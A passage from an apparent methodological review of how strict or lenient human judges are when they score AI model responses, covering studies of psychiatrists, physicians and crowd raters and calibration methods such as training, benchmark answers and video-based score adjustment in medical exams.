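A gap in level is enough to produce a negative alpha. Alpha compares the judges' disagreement about the same response with the disagreement between scores picked at random from everyone's. Some of those random pairs come from the same judge, so they don't contain the gap between judges. If the gap is large, two judges can differ more on the same response than two random scores do. These invented scores show the effect:

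| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous judge | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 |
| Strict judge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |

The two judges never contradict each other about which response is better, and their scores have a correlation of 0.82. But alpha, calculated with squared distances, is −0.28, and the ICC that counts the gap between their scores as error is 0.17.

The psychiatrists disagreed mainly about how good the responses were in general, and much less about which were better. Their scores show the same combination of a negative alpha and a positive ICC. The ICC for boundaries was low, but its 95% range of 0.051 to 0.123 excludes zero, and an ICC of this kind is positive only if the judges' scores tend to rise and fall together. Judge C gave 92% of the responses the same score, so could hardly have reversed anyone's ranking.

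The eight criteria also overlapped more than one would expect from their names. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91. Judge B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, which looks like a halo effect. The same correlation was 0.40 for Judge A and 0.05 for Judge C, whose boundaries scores varied too little to correlate with any other scores.

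### Is a strict standard an error?

After the scoring, each psychiatrist gave a 45- to 60-minute interview. Judge A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed responses that avoided harm, even if they did little good. Judge B worried about safe answers so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. Judge C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances.

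On boundaries, Judge C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Judge C was surprised by how few responses did this. Judge A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

The main objection to adjusting scores is that a severity correction treats Judge C's low scores as bias, when Judge C had a reason for them. An AI doesn't know how isolated a user is or what help they can reach, so it should say that it is an AI. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a number that reflects no expert's judgment. They call averaging a policy choice because it affects which errors an AI system makes and who bears the risk.

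They also doubt that more discussion would help. The psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes in discussion, and longer sessions might produce conformity instead of better judgment. Discussion is also useful only if there is a right answer to find, which Judge B doubted, saying "There's no blood test for a good response."

The objection is strong when someone has to act on a particular score, but much weaker when scores are compared. Suppose a psychiatrist with Judge C's standard scores a model's mental-health answers, and a cardiologist with Judge A's standard scores its answers about heart disease. Even if the model handles boundaries equally well in both fields, it could score 2.1 in psychiatry and 3.8 in cardiology. Both standards may be defensible, but readers who weren't told that they differed would wrongly conclude that the model behaves worse with psychiatric patients.

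Adjusting the scores raises a strict judge's scores and lowers a lenient judge's, so it also doesn't imply that Judge C is mistaken. Judge A's tolerance of missing disclaimers is a standard too, and leaving the scores unadjusted doesn't make that standard neutral.

Whole professions can also differ in what they demand of a response. If nearly all psychiatrists insisted on a disclaimer and cardiologists did not, low scores in psychiatry would reflect that difference, and an evaluator might want to preserve it in the scores. These three psychiatrists had no such consensus, which a single psychiatrist's scores could not have revealed.

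The evidence that the psychiatrists applied principled standards is also weaker than the paper suggests. The interviews came after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have found good reasons for scores they gave partly out of habit. No psychiatrist scored the same response twice, so we don't know how stable their standards were.

The rubric may have caused part of the gap on boundaries. A score of 2 is only for responses that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that has no disclaimer, makes no diagnosis and tells the user to see a doctor fits neither description. Judge C seems to have scored such responses on the missing disclaimer, and Judge A on the referral. They may have disagreed less about psychiatry than about how to score responses the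 rubric doesn't cover.

### Rewriting, reporting separately or adjusting

Rewriting the rubric is usually the best remedy when judges disagree about something anyone can see in the response. The boundaries criterion could become three yes-or-no questions: does the response state that it comes from an AI and not a professional, does it recommend professional care when needed, and does it avoid diagnosing? Judges A and C would probably give the same answers. They would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the evaluator could set that weight openly and apply it in every domain.

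Followers of Rasch have another reason to prefer this remedy. Their central requirement, according to Sachdeva and Boudol, is invariance, which means that a measure should work the same way whoever does the scoring. The boundaries criterion doesn't meet that requirement, and correcting Judge C's scores afterwards wouldn't change that.

A rubric can also become too narrow. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted medical errors in AI answers and had AI judges score them with existing rubrics. The rubrics worked best for facts they explicitly mentioned, and judges using them often missed errors the rubric writers hadn't anticipated. In one example, an answer recommending a hundred times the right dose scored about the same as the safe version. Judges who answer only narrow questions may agree closely but have nowhere to record alarming problems that the questions don't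 cover.

Experts don't necessarily agree about what is alarming. Farrow and colleagues asked 12 clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, whether 117 of the planted errors would change a diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers judged each error, and they agreed on 69.2% of the errors. But they would have agreed on about 68% by chance, because reviewers answered yes 80.3% of the time.

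When wording can't settle a disagreement that affects a decision, it makes more sense to report each judge's scores separately. Someone deciding whether to release a mental-health chatbot would learn little from an average of 3.2 for boundaries, and more from knowing that two psychiatrists found the responses fairly good while a third objected to nearly all of them because they lacked a disclaimer. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to describe their approach before they start, labelling their scores with it, and sending the most disputed responses for closer review. This works only if a domain has several judges, because if just one person represents an approach, we can't separate the approach from that person's habits.

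Adjusting scores is most suitable when judges rank outputs similarly, the gap between them is fairly steady and nobody can explain it. It also suits averages better than individual verdicts. It suits Judge C's boundaries scores poorly, because adding 1.03 points would raise their average to the panel's 3.16 but leave 332 responses with identical scores.

### Two experts who hardly differed

In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues found almost no difference in severity between their judges. They analysed 249 exchanges between students on a university C++ course and CodeHelp, an AI tutor that helps with debugging but avoids giving away solutions. Two subject experts scored every exchange on five criteria, such as whether the tutor identified the mistake and whether its suggested next steps were right.

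The two experts trained on example answers, scored the same 20 exchanges, and then met to resolve ambiguities. Halfway through, they went over the rules again. Their severities in the many-facet Rasch model were −0.036 and 0.036 logits. If an average judge would say yes to a response 50% of the time, the more lenient expert would say yes 50.9% of the time and the stricter one 49.1%. The responses themselves had a standard deviation of about 1 logit.

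The raw scores support this result. The first expert answered yes 63.9% of the time and the second 62.7%. They differed more on individual criteria. The first expert answered yes six percentage points more often on whether the tutor had located the mistake, and four points less often on its next steps. These differences partly cancel in the average.

The paper's estimates of each criterion's difficulty are less convincing. They range from −1.58 to 1.55 logits, with identifying the mistake estimated to be much harder than providing guidance. Yet the experts said yes about 52% of the time for identifying the mistake and only 40% for providing guidance. When both judges score everything, the criterion with fewer yeses should normally get the higher difficulty estimate. The comparison between the two experts doesn't depend on these estimates.

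The experts may have agreed so closely because they had more practice together than the psychiatrists, and because whether a tutor has found a bug is a more factual question than whether it has shown empathy. The researchers also counted "partial" as "no" on four of the criteria, which removed any disagreement between those two answers.

Chance may also partly explain why the two experts were so close. If programming experts in general varied in strictness as much as the examiners in PACES, a British medical examination, two chosen at random would be this close about one time in eight.

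### Physicians on HealthBench

The medical benchmark HealthBench provides a much larger sample. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether an AI response met a criterion. Nearly every case had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of decisions were yes, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.37. HealthBench's developers reported lower agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because their measure gave equal weight to yes and no.

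The analysis divides the variation in the decisions into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician decided | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that individual differences between physicians are small, which is true for a single decision. Over many decisions, however, most of the other variation averages out, while a physician's severity does not. The 2.4% of variance due to differences between physicians corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in how often a physician says yes. The difference between two physicians chosen at random has a standard deviation of about 9 points. If one physician judged 300 responses in a domain on the same criterion, that physician's severity would account for about 90% of the error variance in the domain's average.

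These physicians differed about as much as the psychiatrists, relative to the length of each scale. The psychiatrists' overall averages had a standard deviation of 0.29 points, or 7% of the distance from 1 to 5, and on the six quality criteria it was 11%. Three judges give only a rough estimate, and a yes-or-no scale isn't the same as a five-point one. Still, one paper calls the differences between its judges small and the other calls them serious, even though they are similar in size.

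The 6.6-point figure may be slightly too high, because some physicians who seemed strict had probably just judged harder themes. When Borgohain and Mariathas accounted for each conversation's theme, such as emergency referrals, the physicians' share of the variance fell from 2.4% to 1.8%.

Most of the disagreement concerned particular responses, and missing information seems to have been one cause. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They split on 13.4% of cases with genuine medical uncertainty, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Evaluators could reduce disagreement slightly by writing more complete prompts, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. Screening out unusual physicians would help even less, since removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate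 of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

### When disagreement depends on the AI model

A judge's severity cancels out of a comparison between two models only if the judge is equally severe with both. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives some reason to doubt that judges are. A group of 90 mostly junior physicians and a group of 45 mostly senior ones applied the same rubrics to responses from 23 runs of AI models. The groups agreed poorly on about 6% of cases for the three models with the best agreement, but on 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. These figures don't show which group was stricter, so the cause could be inconsistency instead of severity.

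The psychiatrists' disagreement also varied by model. They differed most over Grok-4 overall, especially on empathy and practical next steps, but on boundaries they differed most over GPT-5. Their scores for GPT-5 on that criterion were 0.92 points from the three-judge average, compared with 0.76 for the next model. Judge C gave almost everything a 2, so the most likely explanation is that Judges A and B gave GPT-5 higher scores than they gave the other models. An evaluator who relied on Judge C alone would have missed most of that difference.

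### Non-expert judges and a changed ranking

The 15 people who scored OpenAI's news summaries were trained for the task but had no specialist expertise. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used these scores to test whether adjusting for severity changes a ranking. The data cover 19 systems, including human-written summaries and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. Where two or more judges scored the same summary, their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 to 0.50. Three judges were mostly severe and three were consistently lenient. One of the severe judges also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

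Of the AI systems, T5 had the highest raw average, followed by a model trained on the news site's own summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After adjustment for judges' strictness, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient judges scored them, and that others had looked weak because harsh judges scored them.

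That explanation is less likely because most judges who scored an article scored all 19 summaries of it, which kept the raw averages fairly well balanced.

The method of adjustment is a bigger problem. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the many-facet Rasch model to each system separately, and each fit has its own zero. Suppose two systems are equally good, with a true quality of 1 logit. Judges who scored the first have an average severity of 0.5, and judges who scored the second have an average of −0.5. If each fit sets its own judges' average to 0, the results are:

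| | True quality | Judges' true average severity | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| System 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The adjustment corrects for severity within each system's panel, but it removes none of the difference between the two panels. Comparing systems also requires putting their panels on one scale. Separate fits would be comparable if the same judges scored every system in the same proportions and were equally strict with each. In this study, the estimated severities varied from system to system, and the paper reports no step that links the 19 scales. Fixing each system's average quality at 0 instead would be worse, because it would make all the systems equal.

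The judges had scored many of the same systems, which links the data in ways that the separate fits ignore. An analyst could fit one model to all the summaries, with one severity for each judge, and then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish couldn't estimate a joint model with the system as an extra facet, but this model doesn't need that facet because every summary already belongs to a system. They describe their results as a proof of concept, and the new ranking shouldn't count as more accurate than the old one until someone repeats the analysis on a common scale.

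DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, also relies on non-experts. Its 123 crowd judges, balanced by gender and ethnicity, each rated the same 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. Niu and colleagues picked five of these judges and 100 conversations at random. The judges' severity varied by 2.49 logits, while the conversations' harmfulness varied by 1.71. Replacing the most lenient judge with the strictest could therefore change a rating more than replacing the least harmful conversation with the most harmful.

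Pairs of these five judges gave the same answer between 28% and 63% of the time. Much of that range comes from one judge who saw almost no harm anywhere, so five other judges might have agreed more often. DICES was also designed to record differing views of harm, so the large disagreements in it are a poor guide to how much trained professionals with a detailed rubric would differ.

### Are judges further apart than models?

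Differences in judges' severity can change a ranking of AI models if different judges score different models and the gap between judges is as large as the gap between models. None of these studies reports both gaps on the same scale.

| Study | Judges | Differences between judges | Differences between what they scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 3 experts | 0.55 points overall, 1.69 on boundaries | No average scores for the four models |
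| Programming tutor | 2 experts | 0.07 logits | One tutor, with a standard deviation of about 1 logit between responses |
| HealthBench | 186 experts | Standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points | No average scores by model |
| News summaries | 15 non-experts | No common scale across systems | Rankings of 19 systems |
| DICES | 5 non-experts | 2.49 logits | One chatbot, with conversations ranging over 1.71 logits |

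In the psychiatrists' boundaries scores, the three judges' averages have a variance of 0.82. Variation within each judge's scores probably brings the total variance to between 1.0 and 1.6. An ICC of 0.087 means that real differences between responses make up 8.7% of that total, so their standard deviation is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points.

Even if those differences depended entirely on which model wrote the response, the average scores of the best and worst of the four models could differ by at most about 1.1 points. Judges A and C were 1.69 points apart. If one of them had scored one model and the other had scored its rival, the choice of psychiatrist would have affected the scores more than the choice of model. The real gap between the models was probably well below 1.1 points, because responses from the same model also differ from one another. Jafari and colleagues could replace this estimate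 with an exact figure by publishing each judge's average score for each model.

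## Experiments on training, rubrics and example answers

Many organisations try to make judges equally strict before scoring starts, to avoid correcting the scores afterwards. Experiments give this approach modest support at best. Training often makes judges more consistent or stricter, but the strict ones usually remain stricter than their colleagues. Feedback on a judge's own severity has worked better, though the main evidence is one trial with beginners.

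Most of these experiments measure agreement, either among judges or with an expert panel. Agreement can rise because the judges become more similar in how strict they are, or because each judge makes fewer random errors. Only a few studies separate the two effects.

### Training and practice scoring

In the most common method, frame-of-reference training, judges score a few examples, compare their scores with their colleagues' or a panel's, and discuss the differences. This should give them a shared idea of what each score means.

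Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, used the many-facet Rasch model to measure judges' severity and consistency separately. Sixteen judges, half of them experienced, scored essays from a university English placement test before and after training. Most were more consistent after training, but they still differed in severity. Every judge had the training, so practice alone could explain the gain in consistency.

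*Re-training writing raters online* found the reverse. Online and face-to-face retraining both brought judges closer together in severity, but consistency barely changed, perhaps because these judges were already consistent. This study had no untrained group either.

Differences in severity can persist, and Eckes cites research in which they lasted for three years. In *Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm*, clinicians rated patients' facial spasms, met to agree on how to use the scales, and rated again about five months later. The gaps between clinicians narrowed somewhat, but the same pattern of high and low raters remained.

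Studies with a comparison group are not much more encouraging. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or none before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies and found inconsistent results. Four of these, by Newble, Pell, Preusche and Weitz and their colleagues, compared examiners who had different amounts of training:

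| Study | Comparison | Strictness | Agreement or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newble, 1980 | 18 examiners with no training, 30 minutes or 2.5 hours | Not reported | No significant gain in agreement after two months |
| Pell, 2008 | Half-day course or none | Trained examiners gave lower marks | Not reported |
| Preusche, 2012 | Three-hour workshop or none | Trained examiners failed more students | Trained examiners' scores varied more |
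| Weitz, 2014 | 21 physicians with a 90-minute workshop or none | Trained physicians were stricter | No measurable gain in accuracy |

Thampy and colleagues point out that greater strictness after training could mean that examiners have moved closer to the intended standard, or that training has suppressed legitimate professional judgment. Training only some of the experts can also distort comparisons between domains. If only the lawyers attend a workshop and it makes them half a point stricter, the model's legal scores will fall by half a point relative to its medical scores.

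Longer training doesn't clearly avoid this. In *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment*, Kogan, Dine and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 94 physicians to a control group or to in-person training followed by online lessons. The 77 who finished watched ten videos of trainees and judged how much supervision each trainee needed. The trained group was right 58.1% of the time and the control group 49.7%.

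The trained physicians also made more observations about each trainee. The labels on these figures seem to be mixed up in the paper's abstract, because the figures add up only if the trained group averaged 3.53 accurate and 2.61 inaccurate observations, against 2.41 and 1.92 for the control group. On that reading, 57% of the trained group's observations were accurate, barely more than the control group's 56%. Kogan and colleagues add that "inappropriate stringency" reduced the benefit of training. Their main results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether the physicians became more similar in severity.

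Training may help most when judges start out inaccurate. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physiotherapists to two 90-minute online discussions or to studying the rubric alone. The participants scored videos of a student testing a patient's hip muscles. The table shows their agreement with the correct scores, measured by weighted kappa.

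| | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion, low agreement at first | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rubric only, low agreement at first | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Discussion, high agreement at first | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Rubric only, high agreement at first | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Discussion helped the weaker judges but not those who were already fairly accurate. Across all 36 judges, the discussion group did not improve significantly more than the other group. The one-month result may partly reflect memory, because the discussion group had gone over two of that test's three videos during training. Kappa also mixes severity with random error, so we can't tell which of the two improved.

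*Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* reports a much bigger gain among six judges of junior doctors' teaching. After the researchers clarified the items and held a workshop, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.64. In the main study, differences involving judges made up only 2.1% of the variance, and severity alone had a minimal effect. The judges had almost no shared understanding at first, so they had a lot of room to improve. The study had no comparison group, and the clearer items may have helped as much as the workshop.

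Some training fails because people don't use it. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* found that intensive training may have increased agreement between psychiatrists but did not change reliability. The follow-up, *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, reported that few of the psychiatrists had followed the interview method they learned. Groups whose interviewers did follow it agreed significantly more, but those interviewers may have been more careful to begin with.

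AI evaluations can have the same weaknesses as the older studies. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven judges scored AI responses on 20 attributes, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then did a second round of scoring. The paper measures how much closer each judge's scores came to those of three experts. The study had no comparison group, so practice or memories of the workshop could account for any improvement.

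### Telling judges how strict they are

Judges can learn from individual feedback whether they are strict, whereas general training leaves them to work this out for themselves. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 people with no scoring experience to receive feedback once, twice or not at all.

Both feedback groups ended up with less extreme severities than the control group. Judges who had feedback twice were more consistent than judges who had it once, giving fewer scores that the Rasch model couldn't predict. The group with two rounds of feedback kept its improvement in severity, whereas the group with one round kept its improvement in consistency. There is no obvious reason for this difference, so it may not recur in another trial.

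Beginners have few habits to give up, but a lawyer with twenty years of practice may have reasons for a strict standard and see no need to change it. Feedback can also make a judge overcorrect, and if a judge changes standards halfway through a project, the earlier and later scores are not directly comparable. Evaluators should therefore give this feedback on practice outputs, before the real scoring begins.

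Practice and feedback seem to work best together. In *Rater training*, a controlled study, repeated practice scoring improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice scores increased the effect. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, says that judges in large testing programmes rarely get immediate feedback because it is expensive to prepare, and proposes automatically choosing some of the responses used for feedback.

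### Benchmark answers

A benchmark answer is an example that a panel has already scored. Judges score it themselves, then see the panel's score and reasons. If every judge knows what a 3 and a 6 look like, a given score should mean the same thing whichever judge gives it.

The largest trial of this idea found no overall benefit. In *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026) randomised 171 doctors from 12 UK medical schools, all trained or experienced examiners. The benchmark group scored two videos of students advising a patient with asthma, one borderline and one good. After each video they read the panel's score and reasons. They then discussed them for ten minutes and scored two new videos from the same task, on a scale from 6 to 27. The control group scored the new videos without seeing the benchmarks first.

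The typical examiner's score was 3.02 points from the average in the benchmark group and 2.51 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only two new videos per examiner, the trial can't separate severity from inconsistency. It was designed to detect a 30% fall in variability and could have missed a smaller one. Examiners in the benchmark group were slightly more confident that their scores would match other examiners', though their scores were no closer.

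Two secondary results look more promising. One concerns the 60 examiners whose first score was far from the average. On the weaker new performance, these outliers were typically 3.02 points from the average in the benchmark group and 4.70 in the control group. But the researchers classed examiners as outliers using a benchmark video for the benchmark group, while the first video the control group saw was one of the two new ones. They therefore seem to have classed control examiners as outliers partly because of the same scores they then compared, which could make the control outliers look more scattered even if the benchmarks had no effect.

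In the benchmark group, 37% of examiners failed the weaker performance, as the panel had, compared with 21% of the control group. The share who failed the good performance also rose, from 6% to 11%, but that increase was not statistically significant. The benchmarks may have clarified the pass mark, or just made examiners stricter.

The panel's standard is also open to question. It gave the weaker performance 15 points, but its 11 members' scores ranged from 10 to 21, and the 171 examiners averaged 18.3. If the panel was too harsh, examiners learned from the benchmarks to be too harsh as well. Judges who move towards a panel will agree with it more even if the panel is wrong.

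*Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* tentatively suggests that benchmarks are most likely to work when they come from the task the judge is about to score, the judge sees them within a day or two of scoring, and the panel's reasons are convincing. Some of the 16 examiners in that study dismissed the panel's score when they found its reasons weak. The large trial met most of these conditions and still found no overall effect. Yeates and colleagues suggest that the total amount of training may matter more than its timing, since Kogan and colleagues had better results from six hours of training spread over three months.

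### Discussion and independence

Training and benchmarking usually include discussion, which makes judges less independent. Suppose the severities of three judges have a variance of 0.08. If they set their standards independently, severity adds 0.08 / 3 = 0.027 to the variance of the panel's average. If discussion leads them all to adopt the most senior judge's standard, they agree more, but their average is less trustworthy because severity adds the full 0.08, the same as with a single judge.

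This is a realistic worry, since Chong and colleagues report that colleagues with more expertise influence examiners. Evaluators can reduce the risk by limiting discussion to practice examples and having judges score the real outputs independently. Judges may still develop a shared standard, but they won't copy one another's mistakes about particular outputs. The three psychiatrists who scored mental-health responses worked this way and still disagreed widely.

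### Detailed rubrics and yes-or-no criteria

Sharing a rubric is not enough to limit the effect of graders' personal standards, although a detailed rubric should help by replacing one broad judgment with several narrow ones. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 people graded introductory programming work with the same rubric. Their grades had almost no reliability, and they were inconsistent even when re-grading their own work.

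Even when a judgment is split into yes-or-no criteria, as suggested earlier for the psychiatrists' rubric, judges can still read each criterion strictly or leniently. Suppose one criterion is whether a memo deals with the deadline for bringing a claim. One lawyer says yes if the memo mentions the deadline, and another says yes only if it works out the date for this client.

Splitting a score into separate criteria helps less if the same judges are strict on every criterion. Suppose judges' rates of saying yes to any one criterion have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Averaging ten criteria cuts the standard deviation to about 3 points if strictness on one criterion is unrelated to strictness on the others, but leaves it at 10 if each judge is equally strict on all ten.

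Narrow criteria can also leave out what experts are needed to judge. Chong and colleagues report that physicians and trained examiners from outside medicine agree well on checklists. But when the non-medical examiners decided who should pass, they misclassified up to 25% of students, perhaps because they couldn't see the medical purpose of some of the students' questions.

Few studies directly test splitting a rubric into separate criteria, and the clearest test used AI judges. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading methods on essays, biology tasks and attempts to make models produce harmful content. Giving the AI judge a single rubric cut its error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Splitting the rubric consistently did worse than simpler methods. People may respond differently, but an evaluator should test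 a split rubric on a few outputs before assuming it helps.

### Hidden pre-scored answers

Judges can drift even after the best training. Essay examination boards check for this by mixing answers with agreed scores into each judge's workload without identifying them. The judge's average gap from the agreed scores measures severity relative to the panel that set them. The scatter around that average indicates inconsistency, and a change in the average over time indicates drift.

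Detecting drift takes many hidden answers. With the remainder variance of 0.42 from the earlier examples, a single score has a random error of about 0.65 points. If a judge scores ten different hidden answers each week, the change in the average gap from one week to the next has a standard error of 0.29, so a drift of 0.3 points would be hard to distinguish from random error. With 50 a week, the standard error is 0.13, and the drift would probably be visible.

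The method also fails if judges recognise the hidden answers and score them more carefully. When it does detect drift, someone still has to retrain the judge and decide what to do about the scores already given.

The American scoring company described earlier used hidden answers, and its judges scored much as the experts did. This is consistent with hidden answers working well, but all the judges were monitored, so the company's record can't show how they would have scored without monitoring.

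### What remains possible with one judge

An evaluation with one judge per domain can still use benchmark answers. In law, for example, a few other lawyers could agree on scores for twenty memos. The evaluator could use some of these memos to train the lawyer who scores the model and hide the rest in that lawyer's workload. The lawyer's scores on the hidden memos would show how strict the lawyer is compared with the panel. This would cost far less than hiring a second lawyer to score everything.

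Hidden repeats can check a judge without a panel. The judge scores some outputs twice, with enough time in between to forget them. If the judge's severity hasn't changed, the average difference between the first and second scores should be close to 0. The spread of the differences shows how consistent the judge is. But this check can't detect a judge who is a full point too strict both times.

A second specialist can also review the rubric before scoring begins, looking for ambiguous criteria and serious errors that no criterion covers. This makes the score less likely to depend on one person's interpretation. The review doesn't produce any scores, so it can't show how strict the judge is.

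None of these methods can compare the lawyer's severity with the physician's. In the earlier example, two AI models scored on average 0.6 points lower in law than in medicine. Suppose benchmark answers show that the lawyer is 0.2 points stricter than a panel of lawyers, while the physician matches a panel of physicians. Correcting for this leaves a gap of 0.4 points. The models may be worse at law, or the panel of lawyers may be 0.4 points stricter than the panel of physicians. More benchmark memos would make the 0.2 estimate more precise but wouldn't explain any of the remaining gap, because the two panels have never scored the same output.

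## Experiments and simulations that link separate judges

Medical schools often have to compare examiners who never score the same student. In the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a common practical exam, students move around a circuit of short tasks, called stations, with an examiner at each. Large schools run several circuits, so each group of examiners sees different students. As with one judge per domain, the live scores can't show whether a low-scoring group had strict examiners or weak students.

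*Developing a video-based method to compare and adjust examiner effects* (Yeates, Cope and colleagues, 2019) introduced video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA), which gives the groups of examiners some of the same work to score. Survey researchers use a similar idea, anchoring vignettes, to compare people who use a rating scale differently.

### How VESCA works

1. The school films a few volunteer students, usually six or eight, at every station of the exam.
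2. Examiners score their live students as usual. They also score three or four films of students at the station they examined, and examiners from every group score the same films.
3. An analyst uses the film scores to estimate each group's severity, usually with the many-facet Rasch model.
4. The analyst adjusts every student's live score for the severity of the group that examined them, including students who were never on film.

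The invented scores below show the reasoning, using simple subtraction instead of the Rasch model.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the shared films | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Average score for the group's own live students | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Adjustment | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Adjusted average for the live students | 20.0 | 18.5 |

Group A scored the same films two points lower than Group B did, so it is two points stricter. Group A's live students scored slightly lower than Group B's, but after adjusting for strictness, they are 1.5 points better.

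VESCA links only examiners who score the same station. An examiner at a chest-examination station scores only films of chest examinations, so the films link that examiner to the chest examiners in other groups but not to the people who score history-taking. The exam doesn't need a link between stations, because every student visits every station.

### Results from three examinations

All three studies in this table used a scale from 6 to 27 points per station.

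| Examination | Students | Films per examiner | Film scoring completed | Gap between strictest and most lenient groups | Pass/fail results changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keele, one exam with four circuits | 113 | 4 | 76% | 1.9 points | 1 to 18, depending on the pass mark |
| Keele, two hospital sites | 126 | 4 | 47% | 1.85 points | 1 |
| Four medical schools | 87 | 3 | 98% | 4.1 points | 17 |

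Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, studied a third-year exam at Keele University with 12 stations and eight groups of examiners. Students of the same ability would have averaged 18.6 with the strictest group and 20.5 with the most lenient, a gap of 1.3 times the standard deviation of the students' averages. The researchers also tested how adjusting scores for these differences would change results at a range of pass marks. Only one result changed at a pass mark of 16.0, which every student had reached before adjustment, while 18 changed at 18.7, because many more students were near that pass mark.

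The second exam took place at two hospitals 37 miles apart. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023), in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, found that the two sites differed by 0.36 points, much less than the examiner groups within one site differed from each other. Raw averages were a poor guide to severity, since the group with the lowest raw average was the second most lenient of the eight after adjustment.

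Only one student's pass/fail result changed, because nearly everyone had scored well above the pass mark. But about a quarter of the students moved up or down the rankings by at least a tenth of the class, and one fell 44 places. An AI leaderboard could be just as sensitive, since small adjustments can reorder models with similar scores.

The largest differences came from a six-station practice exam that four UK medical schools shared. In Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2024), *Inter-school variations in the standard of examiners' graduation-level OSCE judgements*, examiners at the most lenient school scored the same films 3.44 points higher on average than examiners at the strictest. Adjustment raised the overall failure rate only from 15% to 16%, but it lowered the rate at the strictest school from 39% to 9% and raised it at the most lenient from 0% to 22%.

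The papers also report these gaps as percentages, which are not directly comparable. The two Keele papers divide by the maximum score of 27, while the four-school paper divides by the 21 points between the lowest and highest possible scores.

### How much depends on the choice of films

Four films are a small sample, and another four might have given different adjustments. To test this, Yeates and colleagues reanalysed the data from the first Keele exam with some of the film scores deleted, then correlated the new adjustments with the original ones.

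| Film scores kept | Median correlation with the original adjustments | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Three films per examiner | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| Two films | 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| One film | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.91 |
| Four films, 70% of examiners | 0.97 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Four films, 60% of examiners | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Four films, 50% of examiners | 0.78 | 0.29 to 0.93 |

The researchers conclude that three films, or 60% to 70% of examiners, would have given very similar results. This is probably too optimistic, because the reduced data are part of the original data, so the two sets of adjustments share many of the same errors. A fairer test compares adjustments from two pairs of films with no film in common, and these correlated at only 0.41, 0.58 and 0.62.

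The adjustments also depended on which film was used. One film alone gave almost the same adjustments as all four (0.91), while another gave quite different ones (0.36). An evaluator with only one anchor output couldn't tell whether its adjustments were close to those a larger set would give.

### When adjustment makes scores worse

Correlations show whether adjustments are stable, but checking their accuracy requires knowing how good each performance really was, which is possible only in a simulation. Yeates and McCray simulated 60 students, 12 stations and four groups of examiners, using the amounts of severity and random error found at Keele. They gave each student a true score, added the examiners' errors, generated scores for shared films and adjusted the results. They repeated this 1,000 times for each set of conditions.

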